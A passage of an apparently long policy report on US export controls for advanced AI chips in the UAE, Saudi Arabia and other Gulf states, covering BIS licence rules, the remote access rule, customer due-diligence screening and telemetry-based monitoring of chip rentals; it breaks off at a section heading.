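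MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, is not on the list, but BIS promises to look favourably on licence applications that involve it. Latham & Watkins take this as a sign that BIS may also favour other Emirati companies through its licensing policy. Licensing guards against Chinese access better than listing does, because BIS can still attach conditions to each licence.

Licence-free delivery requires that "the ultimate consignee and all end users" be approved on the list, as Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* also explains. This probably does not restrict ordinary cloud rentals, because the EAR define an end user as someone abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and a customer who logs in does not normally receive a chip. If cloud customers did count as end users, Core42 would lose licence-free delivery whenever it bought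 chips for a customer who was not on the list, which would defeat the purpose of listing a company whose business is renting to others. A customer with a long lease of a whole cluster is more likely to count as an end user.

BIS wrote no terms on customer screening or remote access into the list. Companies that use Strategic Trade Authorization, a separate exception for military and other sensitive goods, must meet conditions and keep records. BIS says the American companies can use it to buy thermal imaging cameras for data centres, for example. Listed companies can receive the chips without a licence or that exception. BIS expects the UAE rule to save about 50 licence applications a year across all types of goods, and each application would have given it a chance to set conditions.

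### The deadline of 6 April 2027

The American companies' approvals have no end date, but those of G42 and Core42 do. BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that the two must apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027". Skadden gives the date as 10 April, probably because it counted 270 days from the rule's publication on 14 July, whereas 6 April is 270 days after the rule took effect. The Federal Register text gives 6 April twice, so this report uses that date.

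A note attached to the list is stricter than the introduction. Under the note, both companies' approval expires automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for a company that has become American by then. G42 would be unwise to rely on a change of status without written confirmation from BIS. The rule does not oblige either company to become American, but if they do not, they have to apply for approval like any other Emirati company.

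BIS did not define "U.S. companies". According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised to make G42 American, with US investors holding most of its shares, which would give Washington more oversight. But ownership is only one possible test. BIS's list of American companies refers to where they are headquartered, and the EAR's restrictions on "US persons" depend, for companies, on where they are incorporated. G42 could sell most of its shares to Americans and still be headquartered and incorporated in Abu Dhabi.

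If G42 incorporated in the United States, the controls on Americans who support foreign weapons programmes would apply directly to its cloud services. If it moved its headquarters there, it could also receive chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and the three other countries BIS named in November without the new licence for those destinations, as long as the seller reported the shipments. Neither change would exempt it from the remote access rule.

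If the approvals lapse, G42 and Core42 can keep the chips they already have, but sellers will need licences for new ones. BIS could then set conditions on customers again. After 6 April, readers can check either company's status by looking for a new entry in Supplement No. 8 or a notice from BIS. Articles from July 2026 may be out of date by then.

### Whether the UAE rule removed the limits on Chinese access

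Just Security wrote in summer 2026 that the rule removed limits on China's remote access to data centres in the UAE, because those limits "were imposed through export licenses that no longer apply". This was correct for new deliveries to G42, Core42 and the eight American companies.

The claim is probably also correct for chips that had already arrived. Section 750.7(i) of the EAR releases exporters and foreign buyers from licence conditions once the same items can be exported without a licence. On that reading, the conditions on G42's first batch ended on 10 July, as did those Axios described for Microsoft. BIS could have written the UAE rule to keep them in force, but the rule contains no such provision.

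The claim does not apply to Emirati companies that are not on the list. Suppose the neocloud with a thousand H100s in Abu Dhabi received them under a licence in early 2026. Because it is not on the list, deliveries to it still needed a licence after July, and any limit on its customers remained in force. The UAE rule also did not cancel promises made outside the licensing system, such as G42's agreement with Microsoft. A seller still needed a licence to deliver chips to a Chinese company's own data centre in Dubai, because the company is headquartered in China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported that BIS had reaffirmed this headquarters requirement weeks earlier.

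In July BIS also wrote that approval on the list "does not overcome" the licence requirements in Part 744 of the EAR, which depend on what an item is for and who will use it. At the time, Part 744 contained controls on weapons and military intelligence but nothing on ordinary commercial rentals. In November BIS added the remote access rule to Part 744, as section 744.24. G42 therefore needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, even if it received every chip without one.

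Suppose a manufacturer ships 10,000 B300s to Core42 in January 2027, knowing that Core42 will rent 500 of them to a developer from Hangzhou. The developer's share comes to 27 million TPP, so the manufacturer needs a licence even though Core42 is on the list. If Core42 finds the customer only after delivery, Core42 will probably have to apply for the licence instead. BIS can attach conditions to either licence, so it regains the power over large Chinese rentals that it gave up in July.

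Core42 could lose licence-free chip supply for the whole data centre, as well as that one rental. The control applies to chips that a seller knows are, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "destined for use in data centers" that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Read literally, it covers any later delivery to a data centre with one large Chinese customer, including chips for an Emirati hospital. BIS may not apply the rule so broadly, but an operator whose main advantage is fast delivery has reason to limit how much computing power Chinese customers rent or to house them separately.

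The November rule is still less restrictive than a complete ban on Chinese access. The condition that Axios described would have barred Microsoft from serving any Chinese company, but section 744.24 lets it rent a Chinese company 300 B200s in Abu Dhabi, or thousands for a recommender system. A licence could also require regular reports to BIS on customers. The remote access rule requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on customers' Chinese ownership and control, but this is different from reporting on customers to BIS.

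Just Security's claim was largely right for the listed companies between 10 July and 19 November. It is now out of date for large rentals. Its other criticism, that the UAE appeared to make no new security commitments in exchange for its new status, is still valid.

### Whether the November amendments changed the UAE's position

The November changes that BIS summarised still allow licence-free delivery to companies on the list, but those companies now have the additional duties under section 744.24. BIS amended Part 740, which contains the list, but the changes Morrison Foerster describes delete licence exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule.

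The position of unlisted Emirati companies is less certain because of how BIS drafted the July rule. BIS amended the regulation to name the UAE for the middle tier of chips (3A090.b), but left it unchanged for the most powerful chips (3A090.a). As Baker McKenzie point out, it kept the licence requirement for those chips only through comments in the rule's introduction. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations, so BIS only had to announce that it would keep enforcing it in the UAE.

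In November BIS deleted the worldwide licence requirement. The replacement covers countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and five others named for diversion risks. The UAE is no longer in any of those groups and is not one of the five, and BIS does not mention it in the rule's summary. If the new paragraph on the most powerful chips does not name the UAE either, an unlisted neocloud in Dubai could receive H100s without a licence but would still need one for weaker chips.

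BIS is unlikely to have intended that, so the full amendments probably keep the UAE covered. A seller should confirm this in the current text of section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), because the introduction to the July rule is no longer enough to establish the requirement. The answer determines whether BIS can still set conditions on smaller rentals to Chinese companies by unlisted Emirati companies. Large rentals to Chinese companies need a licence under section 744.24 in any case.

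### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the other Gulf states

Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman are still in D:4, and none of them has a list like the UAE's. Sellers need a licence for advanced chips going to any company there, even an American one. Amazon can receive a rack of Blackwells in Abu Dhabi without a licence but needs one for the same rack in Bahrain or Riyadh. The November rule's exemption for American companies does not extend to the Gulf.

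An operator in these states has to satisfy both its licence and the remote access rule, so the stricter limit applies. Humain could rent 200 B200s to a Chinese company without exceeding the threshold in section 744.24, but the rental would violate its licence if the licence forbids all Chinese access. A statement that Humain "complies with the remote access rule" would therefore not show that it complies with its licence.

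Humain also has a strong reason to be careful, because its known approval covers only a small part of the chips it plans to buy. Sellers will need many more licences for the remaining chips that go to Saudi Arabia, and BIS can refuse those licences or tighten their conditions if it objects to a customer. BIS has less routine leverage over Microsoft in the UAE, where it would have to change the list or use another enforcement power to stop deliveries.

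The export rules that apply depend on the operator's country as well as its owner. The Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo has a controlling interest in Indosat, which reportedly hosts INF Tech in Jakarta. If the seller had delivered the same chips to Ooredoo in Doha, it would have needed a licence, and BIS could have barred the Chinese customer. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund is investing heavily in data infrastructure abroad, according to Just Security, and chips in those projects are subject to the rules for the countries where they are installed.

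Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states to ask for the UAE's terms, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring one of them. If Saudi Arabia got a similar list, Humain's licence conditions would probably end, as G42's did. The UAE's status could also change. Just Security cites the financial ties between President Trump's family and G42's royal owner, and thinks new leadership in Washington might reverse the decision.

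The table is current as of early December 2026. In it, "Section 744.24" stands for the licence requirement for large rentals by Chinese companies and the duty to investigate who owns customers.

| Operator | Authority to receive advanced chips | Duties towards Chinese customers | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Core42, UAE | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | Section 744.24; the agreement with Microsoft; 2025 licence conditions have probably ended | The list entry; summaries of the Microsoft agreement |
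| Microsoft, UAE | No licence needed, no end date | Section 744.24; earlier licence conditions have probably ended | The list entry; Axios's account of the 2024 conditions |
| Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Oracle and the other listed American companies, UAE | No licence needed, no end date | Section 744.24 | The list entry |
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed, no end date | Section 744.24 | The list entry, which excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
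| MGX, UAE | Licence, with favourable review | Section 744.24 and any licence conditions | BIS's statement of policy |
| Unlisted companies, UAE | Licence, if the November text still covers the UAE for the top chips | Section 744.24 and any licence conditions | The application process; licence terms are confidential |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Licence; up to 35,000 Blackwells approved in November 2025 | Section 744.24 and confidential conditions on security and reporting | The number of chips and the existence of conditions |
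| American cloud companies in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain | Licence | Section 744.24 and any licence conditions | The rules; licence terms are confidential |
| Local operators in Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman | Licence | Section 744.24 and any licence conditions | The rules; licence terms are confidential |

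## Identifying the real customer before a contract is signed

A large rental needs a licence under section 744.24 if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, but an operator often cannot tell that from the customer's name and address. The best time to find out is before signing, when the operator can still refuse and the customer still has a reason to answer questions.

For a long time exporters could mostly rely on what customers told them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, part of the Export Administration Regulations, that a company with no red flags has no duty to "go behind" a customer's statements unless the regulations expressly require it. The November rule appears to be such a requirement. It obliges data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, so an operator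 should check what customers say about themselves even when there are no red flags.

### What the due diligence has to cover

The due diligence covers "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China, the other D:5 countries or Macau. This is broader than the headquarters test for a licence. Indirect ownership is held through one or more intermediate companies. A shareholder can control a company without owning a majority of it, for example by holding 30 per cent and having the right to appoint most of the directors.

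BIS's summary of the rule sets no minimum stake and lists no documents, so the operator should record even a 10 per cent holding by a Chinese fund and ask what rights come with it. The wording concerns persons *in* those countries, so nationality alone does not seem to count. A Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and owns a business there is in a different position from a shareholder in Shenzhen. The rule does not require operators to turn people away because of their surnames.

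Companies that only lease space for other firms' servers also have reason to check their tenants. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, which predates the November rule, advises them to ask each tenant how the EAR classify its chips and which licence or exception the seller used to deliver them. A tenant that cannot answer may have unlawfully exported chips, which is a separate problem from who uses them.

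### The warning signs BIS has published

In May 2025 BIS published eleven red flags for AI chips. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is mainly for companies that sell chips, so a Gulf operator will meet the list first as a buyer. It can then apply most of the same signs to its own customers:

- The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022.
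- The customer did receive some before then, but its purchases rose significantly afterwards.
- Its only address is residential, and it wants more chips than a private person could use.
- It has little or no presence online, or the English version of its website differs from the others in a suspicious way.
- Nobody knows where the chips will finally go, or the customer will not say clearly where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
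- The company receiving the goods, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, has no obvious need for many AI chips.
- The customer's address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list.
- The end user's address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
- The purchaser is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country that is not also in a favoured group.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
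- A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

Some of these signs are much more informative than others. Nearly every buyer of AI chips today either started after October 2022 or has bought many more since, so the first two signs apply to Humain and Amazon as much as to a shell company. The sign about D-group countries applies to any buyer in Riyadh. Since the UAE rule, it no longer applies to buyers in Dubai, but that change is not evidence about the buyers themselves.

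The last sign matters most for rentals, and it has no minimum size. In the same document, BIS suggests that sellers get a narrower written assurance from cloud providers that they are not giving access to the chips for training AI models on behalf of China-headquartered parties. A provider whose only Chinese customer ranks products for an online shop could truthfully sign that assurance and still be unable to confirm that it has no Chinese users. Operators should therefore check which of the two statements a seller wants.

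BIS also advised extra scrutiny of data centres with 10 megawatts or more for AI servers. That cut-off is now far too high for remote access. Ten megawatts would power about 5,100 Blackwell chips, not counting cooling, whereas the five racks needed to exceed the threshold in section 744.24 use only about 0.7 megawatts.

Some of BIS's older red flags, written for all kinds of goods, also apply to cloud contracts. For example, a customer may have little business background, know little about the product's performance but want it anyway, or offer cash where buyers would normally seek financing. The November rule amends the part of the EAR that contains this list, so compliance staff should work from the current version.

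A red flag obliges the company to ask questions, and it may go ahead if the answers explain the circumstances. BIS warns that a company that proceeds without such an explanation risks having had "knowledge" of a violation. It can instead decline the deal or submit the information to BIS, for instance in a licence application, and wait.

### Screening step by step

The table sets out a procedure that would meet these duties for most customers. The times are rough estimates.

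| Step | Evidence that counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the contracting company | A company-register extract that the operator orders itself, a business licence, proof that the signatory may sign | Small fees and a day or two |
| Trace ownership to the ultimate parent | Share registers and audited accounts, with percentages at each level | Days where registers are open, weeks where they are not |
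| Establish where the parent has its headquarters | Principal office in the accounts, where executives work and the board meets | Some legal advice, and perhaps a lawful customer lost |
| Check US restricted-party lists | Searches on every company, owner and director found so far | Minutes per name, plus time to clear false matches |
| Ask about end users and resale | Legal name, parent and number of chips for each client | Resistance from resellers, who guard their client lists |
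| Compare the purpose with the computing power | A description of the work and the operator's own estimate of what it needs | A few hours of an engineer's time |
| Record the decision | Dated documents, questions and answers, the name of whoever approved | Staff time, and a file that shows what the operator knew |

In a hypothetical case, a reseller registered in Singapore asks in December 2026 to rent 400 B200 chips from an operator in Riyadh for three years, starting in February. The reseller says it will use them to run customer-service chatbots for online shops in Southeast Asia. At $3.10 per chip per hour, the price implied by the figures for Datasection's Osaka cluster, the contract is worth about $33 million.

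#### The reseller

The operator first checks the company that will sign the contract. The Singapore register shows that two Singaporean residents founded it in 2024 and own all of it. It has an office, a working website and a local bank account. BIS tells sellers to check whether a customer was founded after October 2022, as this one was, but that is common among neoclouds.

The company's ownership is quick to trace because its two founders are at the top of the chain. It is headquartered in Singapore, where both founders work, and neither they nor the company is on a restricted list.

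An operator doing a shallow check would stop at this point and approve the contract, with an accurate file but no knowledge of who would use the chips.

#### The reseller's client

BIS suggests that sellers ask each customer whether it will use the items itself, hold them in stock, resell them to a named buyer or provide cloud services with them. The Riyadh operator asks the reseller a similar question and learns that one client, a company registered in Malaysia, will use 350 of the 400 chips.

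Resellers often resist naming their clients because the operator could then deal with those clients directly. To protect the reseller's business, an outside auditor or law firm can examine the client list in confidence and give the operator only the facts it needs: each client's headquarters, ultimate parent and number of chips. An operator that accepts a refusal has left one of BIS's red flags unresolved.

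The operator now has to repeat the earlier steps for the client. The client is Malaysian, and a check somewhat better than the shallow one would stop there. The Malaysian register lists a single shareholder, a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, and the public can't see who owns that company in the islands' register.

The operator can ask the client for a certified copy of the holding company's share register. It should also check the parent group's audited accounts, because a large group usually lists its subsidiaries there. Here both documents show that a technology group in Shenzhen owns 80 per cent of the holding company and the client's managers own the rest. If the client had supplied only its own ownership chart, the operator would have had nothing to compare it with.

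Law firms advised this kind of tracing even before the November rule. In *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), Crowell & Moring recommended that chip exporters look for the ultimate beneficial owners, the people or companies at the top of a chain of ownership. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, told exporters to identify the parent company and its headquarters before shipment. Both addressed chip deliveries, but the documents that show who owns a buyer also show who owns a company renting chips.

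#### The headquarters and the lists

The group's accounts list Shenzhen as its principal office, and its executives work there, so its headquarters is easy to establish. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates the headquarters test but does not define "headquarters". If a group has its registered office in Singapore and its chief executive in Shenzhen, the safest course is to treat it as Chinese unless BIS advises otherwise. The operator may then turn away a customer it could lawfully have served.

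The operator then searches the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which includes the Entity List and the lists of parties under Treasury sanctions or barred from the arms trade. The operator also searches in Chinese characters, because different Chinese names can look identical in Latin letters. Greenberg Traurig also point to a Pentagon list of companies with ties to the Chinese military and a Treasury list that restricts American investment in such companies. A match on either list would be a reason to ask about military use, though neither list bans renting out computers.

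The Shenzhen group is on none of these lists. If it were on the Entity List, the date of the contract would matter, because in September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. The Federal Register (2025) says this standard follows long-standing Treasury practice. Treasury adds together the stakes of several listed owners, so two with 25 per cent each meet the threshold.

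BIS suspended that extension for a year in November 2025 and has now prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's description of a 50 per cent rule for the Entity List is therefore wrong for now but could become correct before the Riyadh contract begins in February. An operator that records every listed party's shareholding in December will not have to repeat the research in January if the rule takes effect.

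#### The purpose and the decision

The client's 350 B200s have an aggregate TPP of 12.6 million, just over the threshold. A lightly used cluster of that size can generate about a million tokens a second, enough for some 86 million chatbot replies a day at a generous 1,000 tokens each. If the online shops have two million customers between them, the order is many times too large, even with any plausible allowance for busy hours.

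The technical specification is a further clue, because running a chatbot, unlike training a model, does not require one fast network connecting every chip. If the client insists on such a network for all 350 chips, it is probably planning to train a model. The operator should ask why the client needs the network, since there may be a good explanation, such as an unannounced product.

A full check therefore shows that a China-headquartered group would be renting the chips indirectly, above the threshold, and for a purpose that does not fit the order. The operator can refuse the order, or someone in the chain can apply for a licence. The operator could also offer the client fewer than 334 chips, but only if its own chip licence allows Chinese customers and it has no other such customers whose use it should count towards the threshold. A smaller order would still leave the doubt about the client's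 purpose.

Whatever it decides, the operator should keep the register extracts, ownership chart, search results and correspondence, and record the reasons for the decision. The EAR's usual retention period is five years. Fear that a thorough file will later show managers knew too much is not a good reason to avoid keeping one, since deliberate ignorance is no protection and BIS would usually consider it an aggravating factor.

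An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's. If a salesperson in Riyadh has met the client's engineers in Shenzhen and tells nobody, the operator may not be protected by a compliance file that shows no concerns. The operator needs a rule requiring sales staff to report what they learn, and it needs a senior person with the authority to stop a deal.

Greenberg Traurig put the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If BIS valued the transaction at the contract price, the maximum in this case would be about $65 million. A few weeks of research and some lawyers' fees cost far less, although the operator pays for them on every large contract and will probably never face the penalty.

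Screening only establishes who the customer is at the time, so the contract must cover later changes. It should require the reseller to report new clients and changes of ownership, and to impose the same terms on its clients. Greenberg Traurig suggest audit rights, regular renewal of the customer's certifications, and a right to terminate for a breach, preferably with the remaining rent due immediately. These terms must be in the original contract, because a customer with something to hide will not agree to them later.

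### How screening fails

Checks that only look for adverse records miss new shell companies, because a company founded last month has no court cases, no press coverage and no entry on any list. Alibaba reportedly dealt with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell, and a search on the shell's name alone might have found nothing. But a new company cannot normally afford a $33 million contract by itself, so the operator should ask who is providing its bank guarantee, deposit or loan. A large payment from an unrelated company is one of the clearer signs that the check has missed the real customer.

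When chip access is resold, each supplier may have checked its own customer properly while nobody has checked the end user. The problem is worse when the reseller signs before finding clients, because there is no end user to screen yet. An operator can require the reseller to get its approval before any client uses more than a set number of chips. A reseller that reserves a large cluster, names no clients and refuses this term is asking the operator to take all the risk.

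A group can also split its demand among several companies, each with an order too small to attract attention. Screening each order separately will not reveal this, so the operator has to compare new customers with existing ones, looking for shared directors, addresses, bank accounts or technical contacts, and for near-identical specifications that arrive within a few weeks. An operator can compare only its own customers, so if the group spreads its orders among operators in Riyadh, Doha and Dubai, none of them will see the pattern. A chip seller or BIS might see it if the operators reported their customers.

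Headquarters moves are harder to judge because some are genuine. A company may move from Shenzhen to Singapore along with its management, staff and main shareholders. In a nominal move, only the registration changes. The executives stay in Shenzhen, the company still advertises jobs there, and a Chinese parent still consolidates the business in its accounts. A move within weeks of the November rule deserves particular attention, but the date alone does not prove that the move was nominal.

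Carelessness probably accounts for many failures too. An operator may screen a customer well, then renew the contract two years later using the old file, without noticing that the customer has been sold to a new owner.

### What Nvidia and its sellers now demand

Gulf operators also have to satisfy their suppliers, whose conditions differ from the law. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) says the Financial Times reported on 3 November that Nvidia had demanded that 51 per cent of its cloud partners' business be non-Chinese. A Russian summary of the same report, *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (ServerNews, 2026), adds that Nvidia issued no official document, that its sales departments and regional offices passed on the demand orally, and that it applied to all customers, not only those in Asia. If so, it covers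 operators in the Gulf.

An oral demand leaves room for dispute about what to count. Udinmwen describes the limit as a share of revenue, while Stan, summarising a later CNBC report, describes it as a share of the GPUs a provider rents out. A provider that charges Chinese customers higher prices could meet a GPU limit but break a revenue limit. The reports also do not specify whether "Chinese" refers to the contracting company or its ultimate parent. If it means the contracting company, the Riyadh reseller would count as Singaporean.

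Nvidia's limit is also largely unrelated to the threshold in the November rule, so an operator has to calculate both. A provider with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, although those chips total 176 million TPP, nearly 15 times the rule's threshold. If a provider had only 500 B200s, renting 300 to a Chinese company would break Nvidia's limit but stay under the threshold.

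CNBC reported on 26 November, citing two people familiar with the matter, that some sellers now refuse to supply neoclouds that have any Chinese customers. As Stan summarises the report, the condition has no minimum size. An operator with a BIS licence for a Chinese customer could therefore lose its supplier even while complying with the law. The account does not name the sellers or say whether any of them supply the Gulf, and neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department immediately responded to CNBC.

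These refusals make screening more important, but probably also harder. A Chinese company that expects a refusal has less reason to identify itself, and some operators have capacity to fill. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, and that B300 rental prices fell by about 7 per cent in a month. An operator with idle machines and falling prices will be tempted to accept the reseller's first answer about who the customer is.

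### The screening clause of January 2026

BIS's most detailed published terms on cloud customers are in its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China. They do not bind Gulf operators, but they indicate what BIS may ask for in a licence for the Gulf.

Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) policy requires the exporter to obtain a description of the buyer's "Know Your Customer" procedures and send it to BIS. The procedures must exclude military and military-intelligence users, weapons programmes and parties on certain restricted lists. They need not exclude Chinese companies in general, since doing so would make no sense for a data centre in China. An operator that copied these requirements unchanged would therefore screen for the wrong thing under section 744.24.

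The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS can then assess those users before the chips leave the United States. If a Gulf licence required a similar list, an honest answer from the reseller would reveal the Malaysian client's parent in Shenzhen, and a false one would be a misstatement to the US government.

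If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter has to verify a further promise that the buyer and its cloud customers will not transfer the weights of models trained on those chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. The checks therefore cover the finished model as well as the computing time. A Gulf operator could ask every large customer to name who will receive the weights, and write the answer into the contract. This would help to identify cases where an Emirati or Malaysian contractor with no Chinese owner trains models for a Chinese developer, which an ownership search would miss.

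## Checking who uses the chips once a contract is running

After a rental begins, an operator can measure how many chips a customer has and for how long, and can make a good guess at the kind of work being done. Establishing who is using the chips is much harder, because the operator's instruments give the same readings whether the engineers logging in work for a Malaysian start-up or for its parent in Shenzhen. Monitoring therefore can't make up for poor screening before the contract is signed.

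### Counting chips and hours

An operator's scheduling software assigns chips to customer accounts and records when each assignment starts and ends. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, found that providers already keep such data for billing. Customers would find these records very hard or impossible to falsify, which makes them the best evidence of whether a Chinese customer has crossed the threshold in the remote access rule.

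A monthly bill can still mislead, because it usually counts chip-hours while the threshold is based on speed. Suppose a customer rents 250 B200s for 26 days of a 30-day month and 500 for the other four. It uses 204,000 chip-hours, an average of 283 chips or 10.2 million TPP, which would need no licence. But for those four days it had 18 million TPP, above the 12 million threshold. The operator needs an alert based on the number of chips a customer holds at any moment, added up across related accounts.

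Resale creates a larger gap. Suppose the Riyadh operator accepts the reseller's order for 400 B200s on condition that the client with the Shenzhen parent gets no more than 320, or 11.5 million TPP. In May the reseller moves 30 chips from another client to that one, which now has 350 and is over the threshold. The operator's meter still shows 400 chips assigned to the reseller, as it has since February. The operator can require the reseller to send its assignment records, but assigning the chips to each client itself would be safer.

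Providers also collect IP addresses, access times, device identifiers and language settings. Repeated logins from Shenzhen would be a reason to question a customer that calls itself Malaysian, but logins during office hours would not, since Malaysia and China share a time zone. Tan points out that virtual private networks can mask IP addresses, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this information. Even an accurate IP address shows only where the user is, while the November rule depends on where the company has its headquarters. Under that rule, use by a Hangzhou firm's employee in Dubai counts as Chinese, but use by an Emirati firm's engineer visiting Shanghai does not.

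### Inferring the kind of work

The threshold applies whether a Chinese customer trains models or only runs them, so an operator can count TPP without knowing what the chips are used for. The operator does need to know this when the customer relies on the exception for recommender systems or when a licence limits the purpose. It may also want to check how the chips are used if the customer's stated purpose looked doubtful when the contract was signed.

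Providers do not normally inspect customers' code or data, so Heim and colleagues examined what providers could infer without it. One method, which they call compute accounting, multiplies the chips' speed by the time the customer has them. A customer with 320 B200s for 30 days can have used at most about 1.9 × 10^24 operations for 16-bit training. If the operator also measures how busy the chips were, it can make a closer estimate, such as 7.5 × 10^23 operations at 40 per cent utilisation. The total could represent one large training run, hundreds of small experiments or a month of chatbot replies.

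Workload classification means telling apart different uses of the chips, such as training a model and running a public chatbot. In a large training run, many chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet. A public chatbot has outside traffic all the time and usually gets busier during the day. Providers already record power use and network traffic between machines for maintenance, and some also record how heavily each chip uses its processor and memory.

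Classifiers that use such readings have been accurate in tests. Heim and colleagues cite one that was 95 per cent accurate at sorting AI jobs into ten model types, but they doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few hardware configurations. A 5 per cent error rate may also be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

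Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a classifier on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200. They took readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use once a second during 1,404 runs, without looking at any code or data. The classifier distinguished training from other work with about 98 per cent accuracy. This is possible partly because training a model on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. A customer can spread that energy use out, but can't avoid it without training less.

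The classifier's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads of a kind it had not seen before. It detected more than 99 per cent of disguised runs when several chips trained together, but the largest test used eight chips in one machine. The result probably extends to a cluster of 300, since communication between chips gives the classifier more evidence, but the experiments do not establish that.

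False alarms would be a practical problem. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of work that was not training. If that rate held for every 30-second reading, a chip doing ordinary work would set off about 88 false alarms a day. An operator would therefore have to judge the pattern across a whole cluster over hours or days. Some honest customers might still trigger alarms constantly because their work resembles training.

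The approach also seems to work on other makers' chips. *Minos* (2026), a method for managing data centres' power use, groups programs by how their power draw varies over time. On an AMD chip, a small Llama language model produced power spikes throughout its run, while a scientific program left the chip nearly idle between short bursts.

These methods cannot show whether a customer qualifies for the recommender exception. Companies have to train recommender systems too, so even a classifier that correctly detects training cannot show whether the new model will rank videos or write text. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could not check such details without seeing the customer's code or data. They suggested that confidential computing, in which a protected part of the hardware certifies what it has run, could eventually let customers prove specific facts while keeping the rest private.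 For now, an operator that accepts a large "recommendation" contract should get the customer's agreement to an independent audit of the code.

For most large customers, the best procedure is probably the one Heim and colleagues propose, in which the customer declares its purpose, the provider checks the declaration against its readings, and staff investigate when the two do not match. If the Riyadh client said it would run chatbots, three weeks of constant full load with almost no outside traffic would give the operator reason to ask for an explanation. The operator can suspend the account if the client doesn't provide one.

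The readings are also only as reliable as the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not control the machine's underlying software, but large customers often rent "bare metal" machines and install their own operating system. The operator then has to rely on power meters and network equipment outside the servers. An operator that wants to hide a Chinese customer can also falsify the readings before an outsider sees them. Rahman and Tajdari think regulators would need tamper-resistant hardware to prevent this.

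### Reports, audits and site visits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot directly see who is logged in to a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. BIS mentions no regular usage reports in its summary of the remote access rule, though individual licences can require them, as Humain's apparently does. A useful report would list each customer's ultimate parent and the most chips that customer held at any one time. A signed statement that the operator complies with US law would add little.

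Nvidia may soon provide another source of data. On 30 November it said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). An auditor could then check an operator's chip count against Nvidia's. Faisal does not say whether the software records which customer is using each chip. Even if it does, it will not show who owns a reseller's client.

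An independent auditor can learn more by comparing several records than from any one alone. If the customer list accounts for 6,000 chips but power meter readings suggest that 8,000 are under heavy load, the operator has to explain the other 2,000. Invoices and bank receipts may show that a company missing from the customer list is paying for them.

Site visits are better for finding missing chips than hidden users, because inspectors can count servers and check serial numbers but can't see remote customers. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that inspections for smuggling must be random or at very short notice so that companies can't move the evidence first. Surprise is less useful against improper rentals, because an operator can close an account in minutes. Inspectors need logs from previous months,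 preferably copies that the operator sent to a third party at the time and cannot alter.

BIS has at least one export control officer in the UAE. It says in the UAE rule, published in the Federal Register, that it works closely with the Emirati authorities to keep illicit procurement networks from diverting sensitive US goods through the country's ports and airports, which is mainly work on shipments. BIS does not say how many officers it has there or whether they examine data centres' customer records, so their presence is weak evidence that anyone is checking rentals.

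BIS's capacity is a wider problem. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as showing that BIS is already "stretched thin" with hardware exports alone. He expects cloud providers to do most of the vetting of users. He gives no staffing figures from which to estimate how many Gulf sites BIS could inspect in a year. The think tank CSIS, in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, adds that government training and outreach on export controls have slowed, which leaves operators with less help in following a new rule that is still unclear about how to count customers.

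### Why a chip's location does not identify its user

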